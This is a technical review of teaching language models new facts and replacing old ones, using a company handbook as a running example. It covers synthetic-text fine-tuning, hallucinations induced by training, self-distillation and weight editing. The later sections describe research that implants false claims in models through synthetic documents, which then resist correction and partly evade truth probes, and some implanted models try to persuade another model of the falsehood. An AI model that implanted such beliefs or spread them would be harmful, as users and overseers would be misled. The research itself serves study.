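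Generating more text helps only while the text stays varied. An earlier method, SEAL, trains the model that writes the texts, rewarding it for texts that improve the other model's answers. SEAL did best when Tang and colleagues generated little text, but it levelled off as they generated more and finished at 74.2%. By then, its texts were much more alike than those from the other methods.

### Training one model and adding the result to another

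EntiGraph and Active Reading start from pre-trained models that can continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The company's chatbot runs on a chat model, which has had that further training. Continued pre-training on plain documents tends to damage what the chat model learned from it. Repeating the instruction training afterwards is expensive, and developers often keep the data for it private.

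Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, avoid the problem by training a different copy of the model:

1. Take the pre-trained version from which the developer made the chat model. Replace its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start, with the chat model's. This matters most for special formatting tokens that the pre-trained version has not learned to use.
2. Train a LoRA adapter on this version, using the documents and a small set of generated questions and answers.
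3. Add the adapter to the chat model.

The final weights are

$$\theta^* = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \alpha\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change that the adapter learned and $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that sets how much of it to add. Bhushan and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. They tested the method on two IBM technical manuals and ten articles from the collection that EntiGraph used, with free-form questions in each case. These are the results for a 7-billion-weight Mistral chat model:

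| | First manual (15,225 words) | Second manual (33,795 words) | Ten articles (43,254 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, closed-book | 53.7% | 27.5% | 17.6% |
| DKL, closed-book | 73.8% | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| Original model with retrieval | 71.8% | 61.2% | 50.4% |
| DKL with retrieval | 86.6% | 66.9% | 54.6% |

Of the three manuals, the first is closest in length to a staff handbook, and training on it took about seven minutes. The method helped most when the search step missed the right passage, raising accuracy on those questions from 54.2% to 79.3%. A similar Llama model given the same training stayed competitive with the original on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

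The other two columns are less encouraging. After training on the articles, the model still got about three-quarters of the closed-book questions wrong. Before any training on the first manual, the model could already answer more than half of the questions about it, so a lot of its material may have been familiar or easy to work out.

The evidence seems to favor writing questions about every chapter of the manual, although Bhushan and colleagues argue that the generated questions need not cover every document. They tested this claim with questions about only the first three chapters. Compared with training on no questions, closed-book accuracy rose by 26.4 points on those chapters and by 2.7 points on the other two.

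The method also requires the weights of the pre-trained version. Many developers release only the chat model, and a company that uses a model through an online service usually has neither version's weights. The best value of $\alpha$ varies with the documents, so the company would have to search for it again for each new set.

### Whether the strong claim survives

Fine-tuning can add facts to a model. SPA brought a model's score to within a fraction of a point of what it scored with the source passages in its prompt. That model may have already seen those Wikipedia passages, but Davidson and colleagues taught open models invented facts, which the models could not have seen before. It is easy to believe that fine-tuning cannot add facts because the most obvious method, training on the unchanged documents, often fails.

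The weaker claim, that fine-tuning adds facts unreliably, is well supported. Closed-book scores after the best available training ranged from about 26% on ten articles to 91% on 200 short passages. The experiments used different models, amounts of generated text and forms of question, so it is hard to tell how much of that range is due to the documents. A company can't predict how well fine-tuning would work on its own handbook without trying it.

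The main cost is usually generating the text. A 15,000-word handbook has about 20,000 tokens. The company would generate 7 million tokens from it at EntiGraph's ratio and 80 million at SPA's. DKL needs much less, since its generated questions had only half as many words as the documents, but its results were also less consistent. Someone must also check the generated text. Yang, Band and colleagues found no false statements in the sample they checked by hand, but they warn that text generated from a more difficult source could contain some. The company would also have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a new model.

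### A recipe for the handbook

For the repair rule and the other additions in the new edition, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Rewrite each section so that it makes sense alone, with the company's name in place of "we" and "free repairs" in place of "this service". Allen-Zhu and Li found that repeating a person's full name made the facts easier to bring out.
2. Run SPA's seven prompts on every section, many times each. Then give the model pairs of related sections and ask what follows from them together, so that the text includes statements such as "Toasters qualify for 26 months of free repairs".
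3. Ask for reversed statements too, such as "The benefit that ends 26 months after purchase is free repair of electrical goods".
4. Compare every number, date and name in the generated text with the handbook. A wrong repair period that appears in hundreds of texts will be as easy to learn as the right one.
5. Generate questions and answers about every section, and remove any that match the company's test questions.
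6. Mix in ordinary pre-training text. Lin and colleagues used 10% for their smaller collections and about half when they trained on all of Wikipedia.
7. Train the pre-trained version and add the result to the chat model, if both sets of weights are available.

The company should start with perhaps a million tokens of generated text, run its test, and generate more only while the scores keep improving, regardless of the training loss. It should pay particular attention to the reversed and two-step questions, because a model can answer the direct ones correctly by completing a familiar sentence.

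This recipe suits the repair rule better than the refund rule, because the new refund text contradicts a figure the model already learned. Even for the repair rule, the company should retest the questions the model answered correctly before training, because models learn unfamiliar facts slowly and can start giving false answers to other questions as they learn them.

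## How training on new facts causes false answers

Suppose the company's model has always given the right answer about gift cards, which expire after 24 months. After the company trains it on the new repair rule, the model answers "26 months", although the gift-card rule has not changed and was not in the training data. Researchers call this a hallucination. The word has wider uses, but in this section it means a wrong answer to a closed-book question, especially one the model answered correctly before the training.

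When a fine-tuned model gives a false answer, it may have lost the correct fact, or it may still store the fact but fail to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues count both cases as hallucinations, and the user gets the same wrong answer in both. Their 2024 experiments with PaLM 2-S are the starting point for most later work.

### The cost of learning an unknown fact

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions in each run and varied the share that SliCK had classed as Unknown. Each run lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and by the end the model answered every training question correctly. It had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pre-training.

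The model learned answers to known questions much faster than to unknown ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs and then declined. At the peak, the model gave the training answers to most of the known questions but few of the unknown ones.

To test whether the unknown examples did harm or only took the place of more useful ones, Gekhman and colleagues removed them and trained on the remaining known examples. At peak performance, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, however, models trained with the unknown examples did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples. The unknown examples therefore did little harm until the model learned them.

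A simple regression describes the effect:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, when the model has fitted all of the known half and none of the unknown half. When it has fitted the unknown half as well, the predicted accuracy falls by 8.3 × 0.5, to 36.4%. For this mixture Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted drop is close to the measured one.

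The drop is only four points partly because the base model already could not answer about a third of the test questions. The damage is clearer in a model trained only on unknown examples, which answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its peak and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Training on the locations of unfamiliar places also made the model somewhat worse at answering other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. On seven relations that were absent from the training data, the regression showed the same pattern with smaller coefficients (+3.2 and −3.0). Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its existing knowledge.

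### Keeping the old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with three small open models and looked for ways to prevent the damage. They trained on the 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown questions described earlier and tracked accuracy on known questions that they had held out. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights:

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
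|---|---|---|
| All weights, known questions only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Under ordinary training, held-out accuracy rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model learned the format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights lost 11 to 12 points overall, but 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts, which they had answered correctly only some of the time before. That is a bad sign for the company, because its model probably knows the gift-card rule less firmly than it knows which country Milan is in.

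Training only the attention layers protected the old facts but also kept the model from learning new ones. The model still learned to answer in the expected form, and it answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. Its failure to learn new facts fits the common view that feed-forward layers store most facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained other subsets of the weights, held-out accuracy was generally lower when the model learned more new facts, so the choice of layer may matter mainly because it limits how many new facts the model learns. In the two larger models, however, training the whole attention block did not protect the old facts, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

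Self-distillation was the only method they tried that kept most of the old facts and added the new ones. It trains the model to give the new answers while penalizing it for moving away from an earlier copy of itself:

1. Fine-tune the model for one epoch on known questions only, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a copy and freeze it. This copy is the teacher.
3. Continue training the model, now called the student, on the known and unknown questions together, with a loss that has two parts.

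The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\text{KL}\!\left(p_j^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_j^{\text{student}}\right)$$

averaged over the examples in each training step. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_j$ is the set of probabilities that each model gives for the next token at position $j$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets are. If the teacher gives Italy 90% and Greece 10%, and the student gives the same, it is zero. If the student has drifted to 60% and 40%, it is about 0.23. The weight $\lambda$, which Kaplan and colleagues set to 1, determines how much the penalty counts. The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 0.5, sharpens both distributions before the comparison, so that the most probable tokens matter most.

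The penalty applies only to the training questions, yet it also protects the held-out ones. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this happens because similar questions have similar internal vectors, so limiting how far predictions move for one question also limits how far they move for similar ones. The protection seems to come mainly from the most probable tokens. When they applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, it protected old facts about as well as the full penalty did, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

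Limiting changes to the weights was much less effective than limiting changes to the predictions. With LoRA, a low-rank method many companies use to save money, the model ended with 83.4% of the held-out facts at the best setting. With elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that seem most important for known facts, it ended with 82.6%. A company that trains a LoRA adapter should therefore expect only a little protection from it.

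Kaplan and colleagues also tested data more realistic than a list of questions about capitals. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. With ordinary training, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best that any run reached. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training, but the test had only 229 facts, too few to tell those two methods apart.

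### Habit, capacity or interference

Researchers have offered three explanations for the lost facts:

1. Every training example rewards the model for giving an answer. If the model does not know the answers, it learns the habit of guessing.
2. The weights have limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones.
3. Similar subjects have similar internal vectors, so a change to the answer for one interferes with the answers for others.

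Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by inventing places and assigning each to a country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions were otherwise the same, and the model learned all of the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, but by about 4 points after it learned a million facts about places with random identifiers.

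Limited capacity cannot explain this result, because a model running out of capacity would lose old facts whatever the new places were called. A habit of answering unfamiliar questions doesn't explain it well either, since the model practised answering the same number of them each time.

A further experiment varied the resemblance by degrees. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones, and measured how close the untrained model's vectors for the invented names were to its vectors for real cities (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

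| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a key vector $k$ and each answer has an output vector $u$. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

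$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece. The first pair of brackets is large when $y$ is Greece, so the step raises the score of Greece. The second pair determines which other subjects feel the change. Milan's key resembles Bergadena's, so Greece gains on Italy as the answer for Milan too. One step is rarely enough to change the answer, but thousands of similar steps can be, especially if Italy had only a narrow lead.

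The formula predicts the order of the rows in the table but not the size of the differences. Random identifiers have more than half the similarity of realistic names but do only a fifth of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts the order.

Interference explains more directly than a habit of guessing why the model would now say that Milan is in Greece. The questions were about real places, and the model had previously answered them correctly. A habit of guessing should do little harm when the model knows the answer. The experiment does not entirely rule out habit, however, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a place name, and the damage would then also increase with resemblance.

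Habit seems to matter more for questions that the model could never answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen 3 4B, one on ordinary conversations and the other on the same conversations without the claims that the base model could not recall. They asked each version for biographies of 500 people. The first refused 4 requests and the second refused 252, mostly for people about whom the first had given false details. Training on unfamiliar claims had evidently encouraged the model to answer even when it did not know the facts. Both explanations may therefore be right, with interference damaging what the model knew and habit leading it to invent the rest.

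### How early the damage starts

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the damage came late, as the model learned the new facts, but *How do language models learn facts?* reports damage almost at once. In its experiments, a very small model, with 44 million weights, was pre-trained on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned only on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model had lost much of its knowledge of the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people worsened the loss. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

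The known examples in Gekhman and colleagues' data cannot account for the difference, because their model still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly at its peak even when every training example was unknown. The difference may arise because the small model was trained only on biographies, so every new person closely resembled the old ones. If so, the company should worry, because the rules in a handbook also resemble one another. It should test the model on the old rules within the first hundred steps of training rather than at the end of an epoch.

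Fine-tuning the small model on people who had appeared in its earlier training data did not cause this damage. For people who had appeared only rarely, further training raised its accuracy from about 50% to almost 70%. So the damage came from the unfamiliar material, not from further training itself.

Fine-tuning is only one source of false answers. Before any fine-tuning, the small model gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. These answers began as soon as it started to learn facts about individuals in pre-training, although it was less confident about these people than about those in the data.

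### Which questions suffer most

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, investigated which previously learned facts a model gets wrong after training on new ones. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about people it had been taught about, except that the questions on one attribute used people who were new to it. When that attribute was birth year, accuracy on the birth years of people it had already been taught about fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other attributes also fell by about half when the training questions on that attribute used new people. When the questions on an attribute used only people the model had already been taught about, accuracy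 on that attribute fell by about three percentage points at most.

Keeping a few familiar examples of the same kind in training greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the questions about one attribute with questions about people the model didn't know. When they kept the remaining familiar questions, accuracy declined slowly until the new ones were in the majority. When they removed the familiar questions, so that everything the model saw about that attribute was new, accuracy fell sharply even with few new questions. They found the same pattern in EntityQuestions, where replacing all the training examples of one kind with unknown ones lowered accuracy on known questions of that kind by 37 points.

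The errors also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and then tested it on the same questions and variants of them about familiar people. Accuracy fell by 25.6 points on the original question, by 16.6 points on questions that used similar words to ask something different, such as whether the year is even, and by only 6.7 points on questions that had the same meaning in different words. The company should therefore look for errors first in questions that sound like the new rule. For example, training on "How long are repairs free after purchase?" is probably more likely to cause errors on "How long are gift cards valid after purchase?" than on a question about broken toasters.

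Almost all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on short questions and answers, while the recipe for the repair rule uses continued pre-training. Dang and colleagues also tested continued pre-training, using questions and answers joined into plain text. A short run did modest harm. With ten times as much data, training on new birth years reduced accuracy on the known ones from 81.7% to 13.0%, which they attribute to the larger number of training steps. The recipe calls for millions of tokens of generated text, so its risk is closer to that of the longer run, although the text would be much more varied.

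Findings differ on which part of the model causes the errors. Dang and colleagues found that training on facts about unfamiliar people reduced the model's attention to the name in the question, and that penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors. But in the experiments with 44 million weights, attention hardly changed, and a toy network with no attention at all showed the same losses. Kaplan and colleagues' results also point to the feed-forward layers, since training only those layers did as much damage as training the whole model. The findings may be compatible, because an attention layer's output depends on vectors that earlier feed-forward layers have altered, so a penalty on that output constrains both kinds of layer.

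### If the model does not need the new facts

Companies often fine-tune a model to change its tone or format, and the training data contains unfamiliar facts only by accident. The obvious first step is to remove those facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that this prevented the late decline without lowering peak accuracy.

For longer answers, Becker and colleagues split each training response into separate claims, had another model write five questions about each claim, and asked the base model each question twice. They kept a claim if at least two of the questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. A rewriting model then removed the other claims from the response. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

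The main drawback is that the model provides less information. In the biography test, the share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Given those figures, unsupported claims must have fallen from about 9,000 to about 2,000. A company that answers questions about refunds would probably accept that trade-off, but one that sells a brainstorming tool might not.

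Filtering can be too strict. Gekhman and colleagues got better overall results from training on MaybeKnown questions (43.6%) than from training only on HighlyKnown ones (40.5%). In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from around 16% to around 5%.

A second option is to keep the unknown questions and replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with their half-known dataset, and at its peak the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across the whole test, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, and left 41% unanswered. When trained on the original answers, it had attempted every question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. The change therefore led to seven fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Accuracy on the attempted questions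 stayed at 61.8% through all 50 epochs.

If checking the data is too expensive, the company can freeze the feed-forward layers and train only attention. On Alpaca, this lowered quality somewhat. A judge model rated the resulting responses above the reference ones 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after ordinary training, although repeated scores for the same model varied by a point or two. Stopping training early is cheaper still, and the company should do it with any of these methods. In the ordinary Alpaca run, accuracy on known facts peaked after three epochs and fell by more than seven points over the next two.

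### If the model must learn them

None of those methods will teach the model the repair rule. Early stopping is particularly unhelpful here because it works by ending training before the model has learned most of the new facts.

The company should start by adding familiar questions of the same kind as the new ones to the training data. For the repair rule, these would be questions about other time limits that have not changed, such as the one on gift cards. This requires little beyond longer training, but the company has to know which rules the model already gets right, which is another reason to test it beforehand.

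It should then train with self-distillation. In the main experiment, this reduced new learning by about one point. Self-distillation requires access to the weights, enough memory for a second copy of the model, and some care with the settings. A higher $\lambda$ protected more of the old facts but made the model learn new ones much more slowly, and a teacher that had not yet learned the format gave worse results on both old and new facts.

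Some other forms of self-distillation are less dependable. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the model with a worked example in its prompt, and the student learns from text it generates itself. *MixSD* (2026) tested a similar method on a small set of invented facts and measured the effect on the models' skills in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the average score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen 3 model from 82.6% to 43.2%. With self-distillation, the score fell only to 60.6%, but a 1.7-billion-weight model scored lower after self-distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning (5.1% against 14.3%).

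*MixSD* proposes changing the training answers instead. The model writes each answer token by token, taking some tokens from a version with the new fact in its prompt and the rest from a version without it, so that the text is close to what the model would have written anyway. With an even mix, an 8-billion-weight model learned 97% of the facts and kept all of its average score, but the smallest model still lost 16 points. When more of the tokens came from the version without the fact, the 8-billion-weight model learned only 73%.

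Finally, the company can end the training with questions whose answers the model already knows. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on people it did not know and then on people it did, who made up the last 20% of the data. The model answered questions about known facts almost as accurately as one trained only on people it knew. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well, and the late batch helped even with attributes it did not cover. However, this last stage may displace the new facts. In an experiment by Davidson and colleagues, models soon stopped recalling invented facts when they were trained further on unrelated ones. The company should therefore test the repair rule again after this stage.

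All of these methods protect the model's old answers. The company wants this when it adds the repair rule, but not when it changes the refund rule from 30 days to 14. A self-distillation teacher that still gives 30 days would pull the student back towards that answer each time the training data gave 14.

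## Replacing a fact the model already holds

The refund rule is harder to teach than the repair rule because the model already learned the 30-day refund period from last year's handbook. Its pre-training text presumably also included thousands of shops' returns pages, and 30 days is a common period. Training on the new edition does not remove any of this earlier learning.

### Why the old answer survives

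Training on "Customers may claim a refund within 14 days" makes "14" more probable after the words that precede it. The change affects other questions more when the model represents them similarly to that sentence, as Kaplan and colleagues found with their invented places. But the old figure helped the model predict many kinds of text, such as reminder emails, complaints, and replies approving a return on day 25, and the new sentence resembles very little of that text.

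Here is an example in which every number is invented. Suppose the model prefers 30 days to 14 by 45 to 1, whatever the question, and ignore all other answers. Training then multiplies the odds of 14 by a large factor in the trained sentence and by smaller factors elsewhere:

| Prompt | Odds of 14 multiplied by | Chance of 14 before | Chance of 14 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained sentence | 1,000 | 2% | 96% |
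| "When is it too late to get my money back?" | 100 | 2% | 69% |
| "I bought a lamp on 3 March. What is the last day I can return it?" | 20 | 2% | 31% |
| "Write a reply to a customer who wants to return a coat after 20 days." | 5 | 2% | 10% |

If the company tests only the first prompt, it will think the replacement worked. The strength of the model's initial preference for the old answer matters as much as the training. If the model had preferred 30 by only 2 to 1, the same training would have raised the last row to 71%.

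Two results from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fit this picture. In *Believe It or Not*, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta, to treat false claims as true. On most of their measures, the probability the model gave a false claim before this training explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the training worked. They also varied how many different prompts they used to generate the training documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. This made little difference to direct questions, at the top of the table, but with more varied documents the model did much better on questions where the claim mattered only indirectly, at the bottom.

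This evidence is indirect, since nobody in these experiments traced an old answer to the pre-training documents behind it. But when Davidson and colleagues changed invented facts, their models also gave the new answer while still accepting the old one.

### Editing the weights directly

Since fine-tuning reaches some questions and misses others, it is tempting to find the weights that produce "30" and change only those. The best-known method of this kind is ROME, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced. It relies on the view of feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values. The researcher finds a middle layer that matters for recalling the fact, computes the key $k_1$ that the subject produces there, and works out a value $v_1$ that would lead the model to the new answer. Then one calculation changes the layer's second weight matrix $W$. Suresh and Hariharan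 (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give it in this simplified form:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_1$ gives exactly $v_1$, so the edit succeeds for that key by construction. For any other key $k_2$, the output moves by

$$(v_1 - Wk_1)\,\frac{k_1^\top k_2}{k_1^\top k_1}$$

If the fraction is 0.4 for the gift-card rule, the gift-card output gets 40% of the change meant for refunds. This is the same kind of interference that damages old facts in fine-tuning, and in this simple form nothing limits it.

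AlphaEdit, a later method from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent the interference. It estimates the keys of facts worth keeping from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and puts them in a matrix $K_0$. It then multiplies the change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ that leaves only directions those keys do not use, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the outputs for the sampled facts stay the same. In practice almost no direction is completely unused, so the method settles for directions that the keys barely use.

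Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from CounterFact, a dataset that swaps true answers for false ones:

| Method | New answer more probable than old | The same, in other wordings | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

The first two columns make all the methods look better than they are. They compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model too damaged to prefer either would score about 50%, and ROME's 64% is not far above that. AlphaEdit lost 22 points in the last column, so its guarantee did not protect the neighbouring facts. The guarantee covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample, while the test uses subjects chosen for their closeness to the edited ones.

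Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment and got nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits. After 5,000, the new answer scored higher than the old one only 48 to 49% of the time in all four models. Two of the four had partly or almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits, and it is unclear why. The method's success also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen 2.5 but failed on Gemma 2 and Phi-3, perhaps because Gemma rescales the output of its feed-forward layers and Phi-3 merges matrices that the method treats as separate.

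They also had the edited models write text, which was often incoherent even when the probability scores were excellent. They could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. Until somebody does, a score of 99% for an edited model is poor evidence that a customer would get a readable answer.

### Facts that depend on the changed one

A company that changes two or three hundred rules will not reach 5,000 edits. The bigger problem is that other answers depend on each rule. When the refund period becomes 14 days, the last day to return a lamp bought on 3 March becomes 17 March. A reply approving a return on day 20 becomes wrong, and so does any advice to "wait until the end of the month and see". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and found that the prominent editing methods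 of the time often failed to make them.

When ROME edits a fact in a model, even the reverse of the edited sentence needs its own edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives the example of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which the model stores separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle". The paper describes ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them at scale, but some later users of the method seem to have missed this caution.

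In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested editing on real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They compared successive copies from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs. They applied these edits in eight batches to five open models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. Their tests included reworded questions, questions in the voice of a pirate or a detective, questions about related facts that should not change, and questions that combine two facts, such as that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod.

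ROME and MEMIT, its successor for editing many facts together, ruined the model within a few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps edited copies of weights beside the originals, avoided this collapse, but within 10,000 updates it did no better than the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning with small LoRA adapters beat all three. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then declined, unless Thede and colleagues blended each new adapter with the earlier ones. Retrieving the answers from an external store worked best, but the store contained the exact questions and answers used in the updates, an advantage most companies could not provide.

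No method gained much on two-step questions, which require combining two facts, even though the updates included both.

WikiBigEdit mixes facts that changed with facts that were only newly added to Wikidata, so it measures updating in general and can't show how much harder it is to replace a fact than to add one. It also leaves out AlphaEdit, which was not yet widely used. Still, the comparison with plain LoRA training counts against editing methods, since they are meant to do better than that.

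### Training on documents in which the new fact is true

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat the chosen claim as true, whereas editing makes the smallest possible change. Similar generated text helps a model learn facts it has no answer for, but here the documents must also outweigh an answer the model already has.

Slocum and colleagues used it to see whether a model can come to treat a false claim as it treats what it learned in pre-training. They call this "belief", and measure its depth in three ways:

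- generality, meaning that the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning where it matters only indirectly;
- robustness, meaning that the model keeps to the claim when someone challenges it or tells it to think harder;
- internal representation, meaning that the model's vectors for the claim look like its vectors for true statements.

Behaviour and vectors are all that these tests can show, so "belief" here need not mean anything more.

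They chose 24 false claims in four classes:

| Class | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
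| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Strictly, only the last three classes test replacement. The refund rule is most like the second, because 14 days is no less plausible than 30.

For each claim, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
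2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention it (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), then ideas for each kind, then write the documents, and then criticize and revise them.
3. Put a short marker at the start of each document, and leave the marker out of the loss.
4. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Train a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with the pre-training objective.

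They compared the result with AlphaEdit and with prompting, for which they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. (A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation.)

To test generality, they implanted the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the correct figure is 350°F), then gave the models tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally used the false claim in these tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

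To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text based on the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. This makes sense, because the prompt had not changed their weights and they could still produce the original answer. The models trained on documents mostly kept the claim, and some tried to persuade the other model of it. Extra reasoning did not help models reject the claim either. Slocum and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, which considered 350°F ovens in one long answer, acknowledged that this was common advice, and still settled on 450°F.

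Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it what was wrong with a text asserting the law.

For the third measure, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. On most claims, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false. It did the same for prompted models, so passing this test means little. A stricter probe looked for any direction in those vectors that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths, in a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. It identified most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events just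 before. The model may still treat even an identified claim as true, because the probe may have detected the style of the synthetic documents, which used far more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

The test was unfair to AlphaEdit in one respect. The method links a subject to an object, so Slocum and colleagues had to cut each long description into single sentences for it. Adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't help. A short fact like "Refund period: 14 days" suits the method much better than a story about Roman concrete. But a model replying to a customer on day 20 has to reason with the new figure, and the edited models did worst at that kind of task.

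The scoring is another reason for caution. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false or the true version, and Slocum and colleagues left out the answers it found ambiguous, although an ambiguous answer about refunds would still be a problem for a customer.

### What the documents need

Several of their follow-up experiments are relevant to how a company would write its documents. Documents worked better when they agreed with one another and stated the claim plainly. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claim to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. The model usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and by 10,000 it had firmly adopted the plausible claims, as measured by direct questions.

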